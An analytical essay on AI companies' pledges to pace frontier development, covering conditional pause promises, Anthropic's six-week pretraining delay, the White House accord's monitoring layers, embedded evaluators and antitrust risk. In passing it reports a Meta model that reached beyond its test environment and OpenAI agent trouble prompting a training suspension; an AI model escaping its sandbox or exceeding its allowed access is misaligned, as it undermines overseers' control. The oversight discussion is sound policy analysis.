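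A single release by a company outside the agreement could also lead a company that has made safety promises to lower its standards. In April 2025, OpenAI wrote into its safety policy that it might relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards.

Pressure can also come from a company's own staff. More than 1,200 employees of leading developers signed "Pacing the Frontier", a July 2026 statement that asked the US government to support international work on ways to control the pace of automated AI research. It asked for the means to slow down if necessary, not for a pause, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. The signatories included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Shengjia Zhao, chief scientist of Meta's AI laboratory, also signed, two months before Zuckerberg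 distanced the company from a joint slowdown.

The signatories hold a wide range of views. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing could do more harm than good, but preferred a planned approach to a panicked one. John Schulman of Thinking Machines wanted the laboratories to design the mechanisms voluntarily before the government stepped in. Zhao's signature therefore shows that preparing to slow down has senior support at Meta, even though the company's chief executive rejects coordination, but it does not prove that Meta's scientists want to slow down.

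### An accord that Meta did sign

On 29 September Trump and the heads of five companies, together with OpenAI's president, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The six companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. As Infosecurity Magazine describes it, the accord calls for four layers of oversight:

- internal controls that monitor what models can do and how they behave, during training as well as after release
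- an internal team that checks those controls
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure problems are fixed

The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. Microsoft and Amazon, which also train large models, were not among the six signatories, and neither was any developer based outside the United States. The list does not show whether other companies had the chance to sign, so a company's absence does not necessarily mean it refused.

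Meta signed the accord even though Zuckerberg had rejected a joint slowdown the same month. The accord let him promise audits without promising to train more slowly, and the request came from a president who opposed new AI regulation. By Drezner's argument, a company gives up less by conceding to a friendly government than to a rival. Meta would probably have found the same four layers harder to accept if Amodei had proposed them as conditions for joining his plan.

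### "We will stop if everyone stops"

Some campaigners ask companies for a conditional promise. In September 2025 Michaël Trazzi went on hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's London office, asking its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, to say publicly that the company would stop releasing more powerful models if other leading laboratories did too. At Davos in January 2026, an interviewer asked Hassabis whether he would support a pause if every company and country joined. He said he thought so, but this was a personal opinion and did not commit Google to a pause.

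A company that promises to halt if the others do gives up nothing until they agree, so the promise is easy to make and is weak evidence of what the company will do. But it can help in a trust dilemma, where every company would prefer a joint halt and races only for fear that the others will. If every leading company made the promise publicly and could check that the others were keeping it, they could halt together without anyone having to go first. A company that refused even this would reveal that it wanted to race whatever its rivals did.

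A company's promise to slow down if everyone else does is hard to trigger, mainly because it requires every other company to agree. Suppose there are five others and each has an 80% chance of agreeing, independently of the rest. The chance that all five agree is only 33% (0.8⁵). If the promise takes effect once at least four agree, the chance rises to 74%. The ozone treaty used a similar threshold, taking effect once it covered countries responsible for two thirds of world consumption of the chemicals it controlled. A company could make its promise more credible by naming the rivals that must agree and the evidence it would accept, since a vague condition lets it claim indefinitely that somebody has yet to agree.

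A company that stops alone loses time immediately, whether or not anyone follows. Stopping alone is therefore better evidence that the company is serious, but it also gives rivals a chance to take its customers. Anthropic has moved between the two approaches. In its 2023 policy, it promised to hold back its own models if it lacked adequate safeguards for them. By May 2025, it had begun to loosen the details. According to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, it had promised to define its fourth level of safeguards, including the warning signs to test for, before it had a model that needed the third. When it released such a model, it had published only general thresholds for the fourth.

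In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause and made any delay depend partly on whether it had a significant lead. Its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told *TIME* that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". In treaty terms this looks like defection, except that Anthropic had made the promise to the public and could rewrite it. Competitors that had promised less thus weakened one of the industry's strongest commitments without deliberately pressuring Anthropic.

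In June, Anthropic said it would slow down if every rival did the same. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on the software developer's blog Tech Trenches, called this a pledge the company would never have to keep, because one rival would always refuse. Mowshowitz wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included all relevant parties. Amodei has said only that pausing is infeasible and undesirable, and that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe nobody could build AI safely. If he would oppose even a pause that everyone joined, persuading outsiders to join would not change his mind.

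### Anthropic's six weeks

On 30 November, Anthropic announced that it would delay pretraining, the long first stage that gives a model its basic abilities, by at least six weeks. The delay did not depend on what rivals did. Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the decision (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Anthropic also adopted an experimental rule to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model in research on making later models more capable. Safety and security work is exempt.

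UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports what Anthropic is doing during the pause. Dozens of engineers have moved from improving capabilities to safety, security and monitoring, and more than 100 other employees are following. The company has fixed over 18,000 internal vulnerabilities and now trains sensitive models on isolated clusters to make them harder to steal. Smaller-scale research continues, which will make up for some of the lost time.

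Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. CA23 expects Anthropic to have less than a month's lead when it most needs one, so a complete stop of six weeks would use up more than the whole lead. But METR estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, WPXI reported. At double speed, a company that stopped for six weeks would catch up with the schedule set by its earlier pace six weeks after restarting. Anthropic would still give up significant progress it could have made, but the delay would not return it to its 2025 pace.

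OpenAI published its own essay a few hours later. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gave up human control, and that every leading laboratory should be willing to promise the same. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* notes that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that crossed it. Pachocki had already presented the idea on 22 November, so the essay was not simply a reply to Amodei. OpenAI had also suspended training of its most capable models in September, before Anthropic announced any delay. This followed trouble with its own agents, which explains the suspension better than a wish to match a rival.

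Google has kept releasing models, although Hassabis publicly agreed with Amodei in September. It released four versions of Gemini 4 between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a repost on a partisan site. Anthropic also released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after the first pacing essay, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. It has since paused the general release of new frontier models until it can detect misuse better.

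### What outsiders can check

Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date for the training run, so outsiders can't confirm that it moved. Tech Trenches points to one piece of indirect evidence. On 26 October, in the document offering its shares to the public, Anthropic told investors that it had recently delayed pretraining a new model "for more than a month" to protect it from theft. A false statement there could bring legal penalties, so some delay very probably occurred. It is harder to establish how long the delay lasted and whether the company would have been ready in November anyway.

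People inside a company would provide the best check. In October Anthropic gave six METR employees office space, company hardware and access to internal systems, and agreed that METR could publish without prior approval, subject to limited redactions, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company they assess. With this access, METR's staff may be able to tell whether pretraining starts in January and whether researchers observe the 14-day wait. It would help if METR said publicly that it would report on both.

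Outside testers used to see a model mainly just before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing at that stage could not have caught the attack on Hugging Face, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo is trying to become an embedded evaluator, so it has an interest in the conclusion, but the argument is sound. Most pacing proposals concern what happens before release, and a test of the finished model cannot show when training began or what an earlier version did.

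Access has limits in practice. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people cannot audit a frontier laboratory and will spend most of their time keeping up with its documents. According to Tech Trenches, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative in its review of the company, which ran from August to October. Mowshowitz thinks that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has delivered the full access it promised, partly because each has intellectual property to protect. Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution told the Associated Press that such audits remain under company control until companies make their commitments definite and public.

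OpenAI's proposed measure, perplexity, would be even harder for outsiders to use. Amodei welcomed the company's promise to publish its models' perplexity as a step towards a common measure of capability. But Pachocki admits that the figures are difficult to compare between laboratories and don't reflect the gains from step-by-step reasoning. They also come from OpenAI's internal code, so nobody else can reproduce them. Lower perplexity means a better model, so a limit would set a minimum, and a company could stay above it while improving its models in other ways.

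### Can rivals legally agree to slow down?

On 18 September four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), alleging that the companies had illegally agreed to slow down. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) explains their case. They say that slower progress gives subscribers less for their money. They also say that the companies coordinated mainly on 12 September, when Altman, Musk and Hassabis publicly endorsed Amodei's essay, and they cite the July staff statement as an earlier sign of coordination. They do not object to a company slowing down on its own. Meta is not a defendant, so Zuckerberg's refusal has for now spared it a legal risk of agreeing.

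American competition law requires proof of an agreement, and executives who praise the same essay have not necessarily agreed to anything. But if a court found an agreement, a safety motive might not excuse it. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against an association of engineers that had banned competitive bidding, arguing that low prices would lead to dangerous buildings. CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* quotes the plaintiffs' similar argument that competitors may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous".

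A conditional promise could be legally risky even if nobody accepts it. In 2006 the US Federal Trade Commission acted against Valassis, a printer of newspaper coupons, which had told analysts on a public call that it would stop undercutting its only rival if the rival did the same. A company's lawyers therefore have reason to worry when campaigners ask its chief executive to say "we will stop if Google stops", although regulators may well treat a public safety pledge about training schedules more leniently than an offer about prices.

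Companies face less legal risk if they jointly ask Congress for a law, because American courts generally protect joint lobbying from competition claims. Amodei has asked the government for a narrow waiver covering certain safety conversations. Altman says OpenAI does not need to wait for legislation or an exemption before addressing safety. This is true of evaluators and testing, which each company can arrange alone, but a shared limit on training would need the kind of agreement that the lawsuit challenges.

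### Who would gain from the rules

Gomez's complaint that a few American laboratories would write the rules has support among smaller companies. Freedom Bunker reports that Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video start-up Argil, said Amodei's rules would let incumbents keep new competitors out of the market. Government testing, resident evaluators and a wait of 60 to 90 days would be a relatively small burden for a company with $81 billion of new capital. Amodei would apply the law only at or near the frontier, which answers the objection for most start-ups, including Argil, but not for a company trying to reach the frontier with much less money.

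Le Pogam also objects that Amodei writes at length about controlling AI but never discusses how to control the officials who could shut it down. Courts and licensed independent testers could limit such officials' power, but a regulator that can stop a training run will always have some room to favour one company. If nobody has that power, each laboratory will judge its own safety, and Amodei himself says no one should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution.

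The suspicion of self-interest grew in October, when someone leaked a draft bill that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress. The bill would have let only the Commerce Department ask a judge to halt a model, and only over an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. It would also have overridden state rules on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thought the bill was not clearly better than passing nothing. Within days, a member of Anthropic's policy staff said the company would change the section on state law, and Amodei's November essay says that states should be free to go further in most areas. Public criticism seems to have changed Anthropic's stated position on state law.

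Anthropic also had a financial interest in how the public saw its delay. It had listed its shares on 19 November, and they rose almost 16% on the day of the essay. Investors had other reasons to buy, since an index provider was adding the stock that day and the price had fallen the week before. Tech Trenches argues that Anthropic's warnings regularly coincide with launches and fundraising, though its author admits that he cannot prove anyone planned this. Amodei says, however, that Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June and probably lost a significant part of a lead of several months. Caution that loses a company money in one month may help its reputation in another. A delay with a commercial motive can still be useful, but it is unwise to rely on the company to continue once caution is no longer profitable.

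### Which companies have changed course

Meta has changed more than any other company that resisted. Since 2024 it has published a safety policy, promised outside audits in the White House accord and disclosed that one of its models reached beyond a test environment. These steps bring it closer to the companies that favour pacing, but none of them requires slower training. Meta also held back its Muse agent for months, which Zuckerberg says was the company's own decision. He has a reason to say so, but the delay is at least as good evidence that companies can restrain themselves, as he believes, as it is that outside pressure works.

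xAI has accepted rules on severe risks where someone asked for them separately, and was late with its policy when only its reputation was at stake. Google's behaviour fits what commercial developers might be expected to do under weak pressure, which is to endorse the idea and keep to their release dates. Nothing suggests that either has postponed a training run because Anthropic or OpenAI did.

There is no good evidence that pressure has made a company speed up either. Google made four releases in about five weeks, but it had almost certainly begun work on them before anyone proposed a slowdown. The first came only a month after Amodei's September essay, and a model usually takes many months to train and test, so the releases don't show that Google was exploiting its rivals' caution. Anthropic's delay is a better test, because rivals have known about it since late October. If one of them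 brings a training run forward, or shortens its safety tests to launch before Anthropic's next model is ready, that would be the first clear case of a competitor speeding up.

Democrats' sweeping victories in November's midterm elections made a federal safety law more likely, according to The Business Times' *Beyond our control*. If the law imposed the same waiting period on every frontier developer, a company that now gains customers by refusing to slow down would benefit much less from refusing. The company would also have a reason to finish its largest training runs before the law took effect, so Congress would do better to cover models already in training than to announce a distant starting date.
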